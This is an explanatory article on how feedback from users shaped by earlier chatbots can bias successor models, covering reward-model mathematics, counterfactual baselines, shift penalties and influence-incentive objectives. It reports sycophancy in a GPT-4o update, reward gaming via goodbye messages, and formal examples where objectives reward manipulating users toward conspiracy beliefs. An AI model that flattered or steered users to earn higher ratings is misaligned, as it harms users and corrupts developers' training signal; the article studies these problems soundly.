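# Correcting user feedback for the influence of earlier models: counterfactual baselines, shift penalties and exposure reweighting

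## How feedback from past users shapes the next model

Companies that run AI chatbots collect feedback from users and train later versions, called successors, partly on that feedback. By the time a successor's training begins, many of these users have spent months with earlier versions, which may have changed how long they like answers to be, how much reassurance they want, and which opinions sound reasonable to them. If so, their feedback mixes what they would have wanted anyway with preferences they picked up from the earlier model. Researchers have proposed several ways to separate the two, so that companies don't mistake a model's influence for what users would have wanted without it.

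### From a reaction to a trained model

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Developers then adjust it in stages, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes their usual order. The model starts by imitating example answers. A second model, the reward model, then learns from people's judgments to score any answer. Finally, developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. User feedback can enter this process as pairwise choices, ratings or copied answers.

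Pairwise choices have the clearest mathematics. A person sees two answers, A and B, to the same question x and picks one. To learn from the pick, developers need a choice model, an assumed formula that links hidden preferences to observed choices. The standard one goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(B chosen over A) = exp r(x, B) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A))

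Here r(x, A) is the score of answer A, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains exp r as an answer's latent strength, with people usually, but not always, choosing the stronger answer. The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 0.405, the natural logarithm of 60/40, gives 60%. Since nobody observes r directly, developers train a neural network to compute it. They make the choices people made as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs.

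*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta used this method for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The characters went through 15 model versions between January 2024 and April 2025. After the public launch, conversations with each version supplied material for the next. Trained annotators, rather than users, made the most important pairwise choices.

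Users can rate a reply without comparing it to another. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that users of Meta's assistant can attach to a reply. They labelled a million replies by whether each had received a heart and trained a classifier to predict the probability of one. They then used that probability as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. It also wrote "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, against 0.72% for the baseline. Users tend to leave a heart when a conversation closes warmly, so the model learned to say goodbye as well as to be warm.

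When users select, edit or repost an answer, the text ends up in a later training set without passing through the reward model. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model this route with a choice rule that reduces to the Bradley-Terry model when users see two candidates at a time. Suppose the earlier model writes half its answers in style A and half in style B, and users pick B in 60% of the pairs where the styles differ. A quarter of the pairs contain only B and half are mixed, so B makes up 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 55% of the answers that users keep, and the successor imitates that mixture.

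Training against a reward model can move the successor much further. Developers normally add a penalty for straying from the starting model. In the exact solution to the resulting problem, which Zeng and colleagues give, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. With the same reward gap of 0.405 and a starting model that uses the two styles equally, the new model writes in style B 69% of the time when β = 0.5 and 98% of the time when β = 0.1. Real training runs stop short of the exact solution, and real reward models score much besides style. Still, a style preferred by a modest majority of users can become nearly universal in the successor's answers, so a ten-point error about what users want may shift the successor's behavior by far more than ten points.

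### The assumption of fixed preferences

The score r(x, A) depends only on the question and the answer, not on the date, who made the choice, or what that person had been reading. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) point out that preference training generally assumes people's preferences stay the same while the data is collected. If preferences change, the training treats the change as noise. For example, if half the choices date from a time when 50% of people picked B and half from a time when 60% did, the fitted scores imply that about 55% pick B, which was true at neither time.

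One remedy for changing preferences is to give older choices exponentially less weight, so that the model follows present preferences. This helps when the world at large caused the change, but makes matters worse when earlier versions of the model caused it, because it discounts the choices people made before they had much exposure to those versions.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that the standard formulation of machine learning also treats the source of the data as something no model can affect. A deployed model that does affect it can perform well in two ways. It can fit what people already do (learning) or move them toward behavior that is easier to predict or satisfy (steering). A developer who retrains on fresh data and finds the current model still optimal knows only that the model suits the data it helped to produce.

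Frequent retraining offers less protection than one might expect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the running example of Bob, a user whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would object beforehand, but afterwards he sincerely wants more conspiracy content, and a reward model that developers refit to his current answers will favor that content.

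Reward models do go out of date in practice, but this doesn't necessarily mean that annotators' preferences have changed. One of Meta's reward models, trained on data up to September 2024, agreed with 72.5% of the annotators' choices in the September batch but with only 56% to 58% in three later batches. Its agreement with choices made during live chats fell from 61% to about 50%, no better than chance. A later model, trained on everything up to December, agreed with 74% to 75% of the choices in every non-live batch. A single fixed scoring function could hardly do that if annotators had reversed their judgments of the same kinds of answers, so the later batches probably contained different conversations and candidate answers. Nie and colleagues also kept the annotation guidelines nearly constant, so the results provide little evidence about changes among ordinary users.

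### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI had used user ratings in training the update, and the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day.

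OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes how user ratings contributed. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with other changes, including to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favors more agreeable answers, so it likely amplified the shift.

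Automated evaluations of the update generally looked good before its release, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. The user trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a bias toward agreeable answers in the training signal could also affect the test meant to detect it.

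OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so the size of that signal's contribution is unknown. The episode also does not show that earlier versions of ChatGPT created the taste for agreement. People may have enjoyed flattery before they ever used a chatbot. If so, a perfect correction for the influence of earlier models would have left that taste in the ratings, and OpenAI would have needed another remedy.

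### Three histories behind the same numbers

Suppose that in January users see pairs of answers, one in plain paragraphs (style A) and one in bullet points (style B), and choose B 50% of the time. In July they choose B 60% of the time. The fitted gap between the two styles' scores rises from 0 to 0.405, regardless of why users' choices changed.

The users may have changed on their own. Perhaps more of them now read on their phones, where bullet points are easier to scan, and their preference for bullet points would have risen from 50% to 60% even if the chatbot had never existed. This is a natural preference shift, and a successor that uses more bullet points serves these people better.

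Alternatively, the chatbot may have changed users' preferences. In that case, users got used to the bullet points it wrote all spring and began to find paragraphs harder to read. Without the chatbot, they would still choose B 50% of the time in July, so all ten points are an induced preference shift, the part of a change that would not have happened without the system. A company that trains on those ten points mistakes the old model's habits for user demand and builds them into the new model.

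The average could also rise without anyone's preference changing. Suppose the service has enthusiasts, who choose B 80% of the time, and casual users, who choose it 40% of the time. In January the enthusiasts give a quarter of the feedback, so the average is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. By July they give half of it, and the average is 60%. This is selection bias, a distortion that comes from which people and which answers appear in the data. The chatbot may have contributed to it, for instance if people who dislike bullet points stopped using the service.

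Heavy selection is normal in this kind of data. Han and colleagues found that only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages received a heart, and that the hearts clustered in areas such as emotional companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Nie and colleagues observed that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. Meta's team capped each character at 3% of the conversations it selected for training, so that popular characters would not dominate. That cap balances the characters but doesn't correct for how much each user has already talked to the system.

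A real rise will usually combine these causes. If the enthusiasts' share of the feedback grew from 25% to 35%, that alone would lift the average to 54%, and the other six points would have to come from people who changed their minds. Following the same people from January to July would isolate the effect of selection, provided they kept answering. Dividing the remaining six points into natural and induced shift is harder, because it depends on what those people would have chosen without the chatbot, which no log records. Anyone making that division has to specify an alternative, called the counterfactual baseline, and then estimate what would have happened under it.

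### The corrections and their origin

One correction estimates the preferences users would have held under the chosen baseline (their counterfactual preferences) and trains the next model on those estimates. This addresses induced shift and leaves natural shift in place. A shift penalty also addresses induced shift, but it changes the training objective instead of the feedback, reducing the reward a model can earn by changing its users. Exposure reweighting gives less weight to feedback from heavily exposed users. This mainly addresses selection bias, and it reduces induced shift only if lightly exposed users have changed less.

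In the bullet-point example, the right correction depends on why the figure rose. If the rise came from enthusiasts who answered more often, and they are also the heaviest users, reweighting them back to a quarter of the feedback restores the true 50%. If the chatbot changed all its users equally, the same reweighting leaves the figure at 60%. If the users changed on their own, the successor should follow them, and pulling the figure back toward 50% introduces an error.

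These methods come mostly from research on recommender systems. For example, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes how to estimate counterfactual preferences and penalize shifts. A recommender system selects a few items, such as videos, posts or products, from a large catalogue to show a user, generally to get as much engagement as possible. It records which items the user picks and uses that record to decide what to show next.

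Such a system can log both the items it offered and the one the user took, and fitting a choice model requires both. A chatbot's log often has only one newly written answer to a prompt, with no alternatives. Reactions can also be rare. Users gave Meta's hearts to about one message in a thousand.

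## How much language models change what their users want

Every correction discards or distorts some of what users say they want, so it is justified only if models change their users enough to matter. Researchers have measured changes in people's opinions, writing and attachment to a chatbot, but they have seldom measured changes in which of two answers to the same question a person would choose. Only this last kind of change directly biases the labels that train a reward model. For example, a user who adopts a chatbot's view of tax policy may still choose the same answers about cooking or code.

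A one-point shift in users' taste, which most opinion researchers would call negligible, could matter to a developer who trains with a weak penalty (a small β). Suppose exposure to earlier versions raises the share of choices that go to bullet points from 50% to 51%. The fitted gap between the two styles' scores is then ln(51/49), or about 0.04. If the starting model uses both styles equally, the exact solution for penalized training gives a successor that uses bullet points 52% of the time when β = 0.5, and 60% of the time when β = 0.1.

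### Opinions

Covert persuasion during ordinary use seems to change opinions very little. In a preregistered field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

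Other experiments also find large effects when people agree to be argued with. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI was more persuasive even when the human experts chose their issues and researched them beforehand. Its advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster, since coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes an election study in which a chat of about six minutes moved American voters' support by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale.

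Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla argue that such experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence that the persuasive power measured in studies has carried over to the real world.

The covert condition is the better guide to ordinary feedback, since most people don't open a chatbot to be talked out of their views. But it is still a poor guide to changes in taste. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for eight weeks may rarely mention economic policy, but every answer exposes them to the model's usual length, tone and formatting. That exposure is far greater, and the experiment doesn't show whether its effect would be greater too.

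What a model argues can also affect the ratings it receives. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The model could substantially raise or lower their belief in the theory. Participants who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against it. A company training on those ratings would reward the model for promoting conspiracy theories, even if users' preferences about answers had not changed.

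### Writing

Language models influence opinions partly through writing tools. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an AI assistant whose suggestions favored one side. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), these people were twice as likely as those without AI help to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant's side, and more likely to report that opinion in a survey afterwards.

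*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* extends this to two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an assistant offered biased autocomplete suggestions. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly half a point on a five-point scale. Attitudes shifted even when participants did not accept the suggestions, and warning them about possible bias made no meaningful difference. These are large effects for one session, but the researchers had built the assistants to take sides and surveyed people right after writing.

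*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this can happen without anyone feeling pushed. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had selected the ideas they considered. Pairwise feedback has a similar limit, because a user who prefers paragraphs can't show it by choosing between two answers that both use bullet points.

Other experiments look at the text itself. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to a language model. About half of those 55 let it generate little or none of the essay, and their work resembled that of the 45 people without access. Among the people who relied on it heavily, the proportion of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the control group. (This is a relative increase,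 not a rise of 68.9 percentage points.)

That comparison wasn't randomized, because participants chose how heavily to use the model. People with no firm view on money and happiness may have been the most willing to let it write for them. A second test avoids this problem by using 86 essays that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three models the students' first drafts and the expert feedback the students had received, then compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The models' changes were large and went in a common direction, unlike the students' small changes, which went in many directions. Even when told to fix only the grammar, the models sometimes altered an essay's conclusion.

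Both tests measure what a model does to a text, and neither shows that a writer's preferences changed. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as the control group, so feedback consisting only of satisfaction ratings would not have revealed the loss.

Over longer periods, people's writing has moved both toward and away from the style of language models. In *Writing in Symbiosis*, Doshi and Li followed 2,100 people who posted public chat messages from before to after the release of ChatGPT. They counted text as AI-like if a current model could predict it much more easily than an older model trained only on writing from before 2022. They found that 18% of these people moved toward the AI-like style, while 21% kept their writing distinct from it. Average AI-likeness rose by 23% in the chat messages and 15% in scientific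 papers by mid-2023, then fell by 18% and 12% from those peaks, roughly back to its starting levels.

Doshi and Li attribute the reversal to writers avoiding a style that had become embarrassing. The data are observational, though, and text a person wrote under a model's influence can look the same as text a model wrote for them. It is harder to have a model speak for you, and Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* reports on a Max Planck Institute analysis of 740,000 hours of talks, podcasts and other recordings, in which speakers began using words that language models overuse, such as "delve" and "meticulous".

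These changes could reach a successor model through text that users write, edit or repost. They are weaker evidence of a change in pairwise labels, because a person who has picked up "delve" might not care whether an answer contains it, and a writer who has learned to avoid AI-sounding prose might prefer the answer without it.

### Attachment

Two trials followed chatbot users for about a month. The more informative one about dose, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a language model that differed in how much they sought a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, simulating emotion or claiming experiences of their own. The researchers made these versions by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to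 this behavior and adding or subtracting set amounts of it. The versions ranged from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm), with the unmodified model at 0. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

People with the warmer versions became more attached. On a 100-point scale, they scored about 6 points higher than people with the colder versions for sadness at conversations ending, and nearly 6 points higher for wanting AI companionship in the future. Sadness at parting grew in every group over the month, somewhat faster with the warm versions, and mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Attachment peaked at a moderate warmth of about +0.5. Kirk and colleagues place the median model released in 2025 at +0.28, which puts many products closer to the peak than to either extreme.

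In the other trial, from MIT and OpenAI, 981 people were asked to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The researchers randomized whether people typed or spoke, and whether conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. People who spent more time with the chatbot were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the month, even after allowing for their dependence at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, averaging anywhere from 1 to nearly 28 minutes a day. Growing dependence may have led people to talk longer, or loneliness during the month may have increased both.

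Kirk and colleagues randomized the character of the model, and Fang and colleagues randomized the mode and topic of conversation, but neither trial randomized the amount of daily use. This is a serious gap for exposure reweighting, which depends on knowing how additional use changes a person. Fang and colleagues also had no group without a chatbot, and they warn that holidays or the season could explain some of the average changes.

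### The demand for GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, and many users demanded the old model back. One possible explanation is that GPT-4o, which had a sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew that April, had taught its users to want warmth and praise.

The demand is consistent with that, but it could also have arisen if those users had always liked a warm manner and had stayed with ChatGPT because GPT-4o provided it. Some may have built working habits around GPT-4o or found GPT-5 worse at particular tasks. The people who protested were also not a random sample, since users who didn't mind the change had little reason to post about it. The main problem is that everyone who missed GPT-4o had used it. To tell whether using it had changed their tastes, researchers would need to randomly assign similar people to use GPT-4o or not, then compare how the two groups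 judged both models.

Kirk and colleagues' trial provides part of this comparison because it randomly assigned who talked to a warm model. It makes it plausible that acquired attachment contributed to the reaction, but doesn't show how much. Attachment to a model is also different from preferring its answers, so a devoted GPT-4o user might not pick its reply in a blind comparison.

### After the exposure stops

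Few experiments have followed people long enough to show how long a language model's influence lasts. If it fades within days, feedback from people returning after a break may need little correction, but if it lasts for months, it affects even former heavy users' ratings.

The evidence suggests that changes in users' opinions persist to some extent. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes personalized conversations in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken participants' views on housing, immigration and economic policy. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their views, and the effect lasted up to 21 days. But later corrections can reverse such changes, as they did for the AI-induced belief in Costello and colleagues' experiments.

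For attachment, Kirk and colleagues ran a parallel trial in which 1,506 other people had just one conversation. A month later, those who had talked to a warm version did not want AI companionship detectably more than those who had talked to a cold one (a difference of 1.3 points, against 5.8 after a month of regular conversations). The larger effect among regular users could come from repetition, from recency or from both, because they answered at the end of their month of conversations, while the others had gone a month without any. Only a later follow-up of the regular users could separate the two explanations.

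*Role Reversals* describes experiments at Washington University in St. Louis with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Participants who thought their choices would help train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even when it cost them money, because they wanted to teach it fairness. They kept doing this later, when no AI was involved. If people who give feedback to chatbots behave similarly, some of their choices reflect what they think a model should learn rather than which answer they would like to receive.

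### Taste in answers

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest long-term measurement. In November 2023, 1,500 people wrote a few sentences about how they wanted AI to behave and rated answers from various models. The researchers brought 530 of them back in September 2025. Daily use of language models in this group had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. Yet when the participants saw their 2023 statements, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Among the specific wishes in the statements, only the desire for personalized guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

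This is some evidence against a large shift, but the measure could miss one. Showing people their own words and asking whether they still agree encourages them to say yes. People could also still agree with a general statement, such as a wish for honest, concise answers, after their sense of which answers are honest or concise had changed considerably. Almost everyone's exposure had grown, so there was no unexposed group to show how preferences would have changed anyway. A natural shift could therefore have cancelled out an induced shift in the opposite direction.

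The participants' choices are better evidence than their statements. In 2025, the researchers showed participants answers from four unlabelled models, including one they had trained on the pooled ratings from 2023. The odds of choosing that model's first answer were 1.31 times the odds of choosing the answer from the model it was built on. Ratings given before most of this group's heavy use still helped predict what they liked two years later.

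Training on the old ratings, whether pooled or tailored to each person, had also made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship. The participants gave higher scores to answers with more of these traits. This suggests that the ratings already reflected a taste for flattery when only about one in twenty of the returning participants used a language model daily. It doesn't prove that people had this taste before they used language models, since four in five had tried one by then, and preference training can lengthen answers by itself. But it is evidence against attributing the whole taste to long exposure, in this group or among the users of GPT-4o.

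In the month-long trial of warm and cold models, the warm models' lead in engagement ratings shrank with exposure, which is the opposite of what people worry about. Participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging after the twentieth. They had tired a little of the warm models and grown fonder of the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two throughout the month.

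Feedback from new users would overstate how much people go on to enjoy a style like this, and a correction that shifted weight toward new users would make the successor warmer. We don't know whether the same holds for bullet points or long answers. Each participant also rated only one version. A score that falls from 70 to 65 may reflect boredom with a conversation partner, and the same person might still choose a warm answer over a cold one shown beside it.

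Users may also change their ratings because they have learned more about an answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reports that participants often revised their ratings after acting on a model's answers, especially their ratings of accuracy and relevance. Someone who tries a recipe and finds it inedible, for example, has good reason to lower its rating. A correction that treated every later change in rating as the model's influence would discard this information.

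None of these studies directly measured an induced shift in taste. To do so, researchers would randomly assign people to different answer styles for several months, then have everyone choose between the same pairs of answers without knowing where they came from. If people who had been given bullet points chose them more often than people who had been given paragraphs, exposure would have caused the difference.

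Such a trial would have to be large to detect a small effect. With one choice per person, two groups of about 400 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 50% and 51% would take about 39,000 people in each group. Asking each person for several choices would reduce those numbers, but less than proportionally, because one person's choices tend to be alike. PRISM-X had 530 participants and the month-long trial about 2,000, so even with the right design, studies of that size could easily have missed a one-point shift. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run the larger trial.

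## Choosing the baseline: what "without the model" means

A trial that gave some people chatbot answers in bullet points and others answers in paragraphs for several months would measure the influence of one style relative to the other. It would not show what either group would have come to like without a chatbot. Every measure of influence depends on its counterfactual baseline, so changing the baseline can make a large shift look negligible.

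### Four candidate baselines

Suppose the same users choose bullet points 50% of the time in January and 60% in July, and we somehow know what they would have chosen in July under other conditions. Without any chatbot, the figure would have been 53%, because more of them read on their phones by then. With a chatbot that formatted its answers at random, it would have been 55%, because even that would have shown them more bullet points than they would have seen without a chatbot. With the company's previous model, which also favored bullet points, it would have been 58%.

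| Baseline | Bullet-point share under the baseline | Influence | What does not count as influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' starting preferences | 50% | 10 points | Nothing (even the effect of phones counts) |
| No chatbot | 53% | 7 points | Changes that would have happened anyway |
| Random formatting | 55% | 5 points | Those changes, plus the effect of using any chatbot |
| Previous model | 58% | 2 points | Whatever the previous model would also have caused |

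Starting preferences are the easiest baseline to use, because a company that recorded them doesn't have to guess how they would have changed without the model. In their 2022 paper on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues call this baseline "very crude", since preferences change for many reasons. They also warn that a system built only to minimize departures from it would act to keep users' preferences from changing.

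The no-chatbot baseline matches the definition of an induced preference shift, but it is vague. Someone without ChatGPT might use a rival chatbot or a search engine, or ask a knowledgeable friend, and each could leave them with different tastes. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues had to decide what "doing nothing" meant for a recommender even in a toy example about clickbait. They defined it as showing ordinary news, roughly what a site that ranks posts by upvotes would show, and admitted that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

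This problem disappears inside a mathematical model, where the no-influence baseline comes from setting the influence to zero. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) studies predictions that change what they predict. Suppose 60% of people would answer yes to a question if nobody published a forecast, and a forecast pulls that share 30% of the way toward itself. Setting the 30% to zero gives the baseline of 60%. A forecast of 60% leaves the share unchanged, but a forecast of 67.5% raises it to 0.3 × 67.5% + 0.7 × 60% = 62.25%, which is 2.25 points above the baseline. The 67.5% forecast misses the new share by about five points, yet it has the lowest expected squared error because individual answers are easier to predict when the population is more lopsided. Tsoy and colleagues say that whether such a shift is good or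 bad usually depends on the context.

The ideal baseline in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper is a user who could see and take in all the available content and had full control over how their preferences developed. Nobody can observe such a user, so a recommender that shows items at random is used as a stand-in. Random selection at least removes the recommender's own choices, but it isn't neutral, because it still reflects the mix of content in the catalogue. If the catalogue is full of celebrity gossip, most of the items shown will be too.

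An ordinary test compares a new version of the model with the current one, so the current version is the baseline. Such a test can show whether the new version makes matters worse, but it can't detect an influence that both versions share.

The right baseline depends partly on what the system is for. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, suggest that the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor, who is also supposed to change the student.

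### A formal definition of influence

Researchers usually model a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes the state of the world and takes an action, the state changes, and a reward function scores the result. That function stays the same throughout. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues introduce the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, in which the reward function can change too. It has five parts:

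- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the user, where a cognitive state θ covers anything that affects the user's judgments, including preferences, beliefs and emotions
- A, the actions available to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads from world state s and cognitive state θ to the new pair s′ and θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a user in cognitive state θ gives to a step

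Because the system's actions affect θ, they affect who will judge its later actions. The same step can also have several scores, one for each cognitive state, and the mathematics doesn't determine which score should count.

To define influence, Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy, π_noop, that always does nothing. Under this policy the user passes through a sequence of cognitive states, ξ^θ = (θ_0, …, θ_{H−1}), over H steps. The probabilities of the possible sequences make up the natural reward evolution. A policy π influences the user if it changes those probabilities:

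P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it influences the user. This definition doesn't require intent, so accidental side effects count. It also gives only a yes or no answer, so a trivial change in the user counts as much as a large one.

Kanwal and Tran measure the amount instead. At each time t they take the distance between the preferences expected under the system's policy π and those expected under a reference policy π_0:

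Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π0[θ_t])

They then require that Δ(t) never exceed a fixed maximum and that its sum over time stay within an "influence budget". Because the sum grows for as long as the gap lasts, a small lasting influence can use as much of the budget as a large brief one.

Comparing expected preferences can miss a change that comparing probabilities would catch. Suppose every user would have chosen bullet points 50% of the time without the system, but the system moves half of them to 30% and the other half to 70%. The average is still 50%, so Kanwal and Tran's measure would be zero if applied to the average user, even though the system had changed every user's preferences.

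### When influence pays

Bob, the user whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, shows how an objective can reward influence. At each step the system either leaves him alone or pushes conspiracy content. A push makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his original state one step after the pushing stops. Carroll and colleagues give his judgments these scores:

| Who is judging | Leave Bob alone | Push conspiracy content |
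|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracist Bob | −100 | 100 |

A natural choice is the real-time objective, which aims to satisfy users as they are at each moment by maximizing the expected value of Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}). Leaving Bob alone for H steps gives a total reward of 10H. Pushing at every step gives −100 + 100(H − 1), because Bob's original preferences apply only to the first push. Leaving him alone is better over two steps (20 versus 0), but pushing is better over three (100 versus 30), and its advantage grows by 90 with each further step.

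Influencing the user can earn a higher total score even when both the original and the influenced user prefer inaction. In another example from the same paper, the original user scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced user scores them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, influencing the user twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while doing nothing for all three steps earns only 15. The first total is higher because the influenced user scores both actions 20 points higher than the original user does.

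Pairwise choices depend only on the gap between two scores, which here is 5 for both users, so they would not show that one user gives higher scores overall. Hearts, star ratings and engagement would, so training on them can reward a model for making users easier to please.

Ordinary preference training may create an even stronger incentive to influence users. Because annotators judge an answer after reading it, Carroll and colleagues compare this training to a final-reward objective, in which the user judges every step as the person they have become by the end. Under that objective, even a single push toward conspiracy theories scores higher than inaction. Conspiracist Bob gives the push 100, while original Bob would have given inaction only 10.

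### Letting the baseline judge

An obvious remedy is to avoid relying on the judgments of users whom the system has influenced. Four objectives in the 2024 paper do this in different ways.

The initial-reward objective uses the preferences the user had at the start:

maximize E[ Σ_t R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

The natural-shifts objective uses the preferences the user would have had at each step under inaction, weighted by their probability:

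maximize E[ Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

The constrained real-time objective goes back to the user's current preferences, but allows only policies that leave their development unchanged:

maximize E[ Σ_t R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ] subject to P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

The last one, ParetoUD, uses every set of preferences the user could come to have. Write EU_θ(π) for the total score that policy π can expect from a user in cognitive state θ. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

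EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one such that no other is at least as good for every θ and better for at least one.

If Bob starts out in his original state, all four leave him alone. But scoring by natural preferences isn't enough to prevent unwanted influence, as shown by another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. If left alone, he keeps the ambition but never pursues it. An AI assistant could motivate him to write, but once he became a poet he would hate it and score his life at −10 per step.

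If the assistant does nothing, Derek remains ambitious, so the natural-shifts objective scores every outcome by ambitious Derek's preferences. He wants to be a poet, so the best policy makes him one and keeps him one. The preferences he has as an unhappy poet don't count, because he would never have developed them without the assistant. The initial-reward objective gives the same result for the same reason.

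| Objective | Best policy for Bob | Best policy for Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time (three or more steps) | Push | Leave alone |
| Final reward | Push | Encourage until the last step |
| Initial reward | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Natural shifts | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone |

So a company could estimate its users' counterfactual preferences perfectly, train the successor on them, and still get a model that changes its users. For example, people who have never used a chatbot may prefer warm answers. A successor trained on that preference would be warm, and talking to it could leave them more attached to it, as happened to people assigned warm models in the month-long British trial. Removing past influence from the feedback doesn't prevent the next model from influencing users, which requires a constraint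 or a penalty on the model itself.

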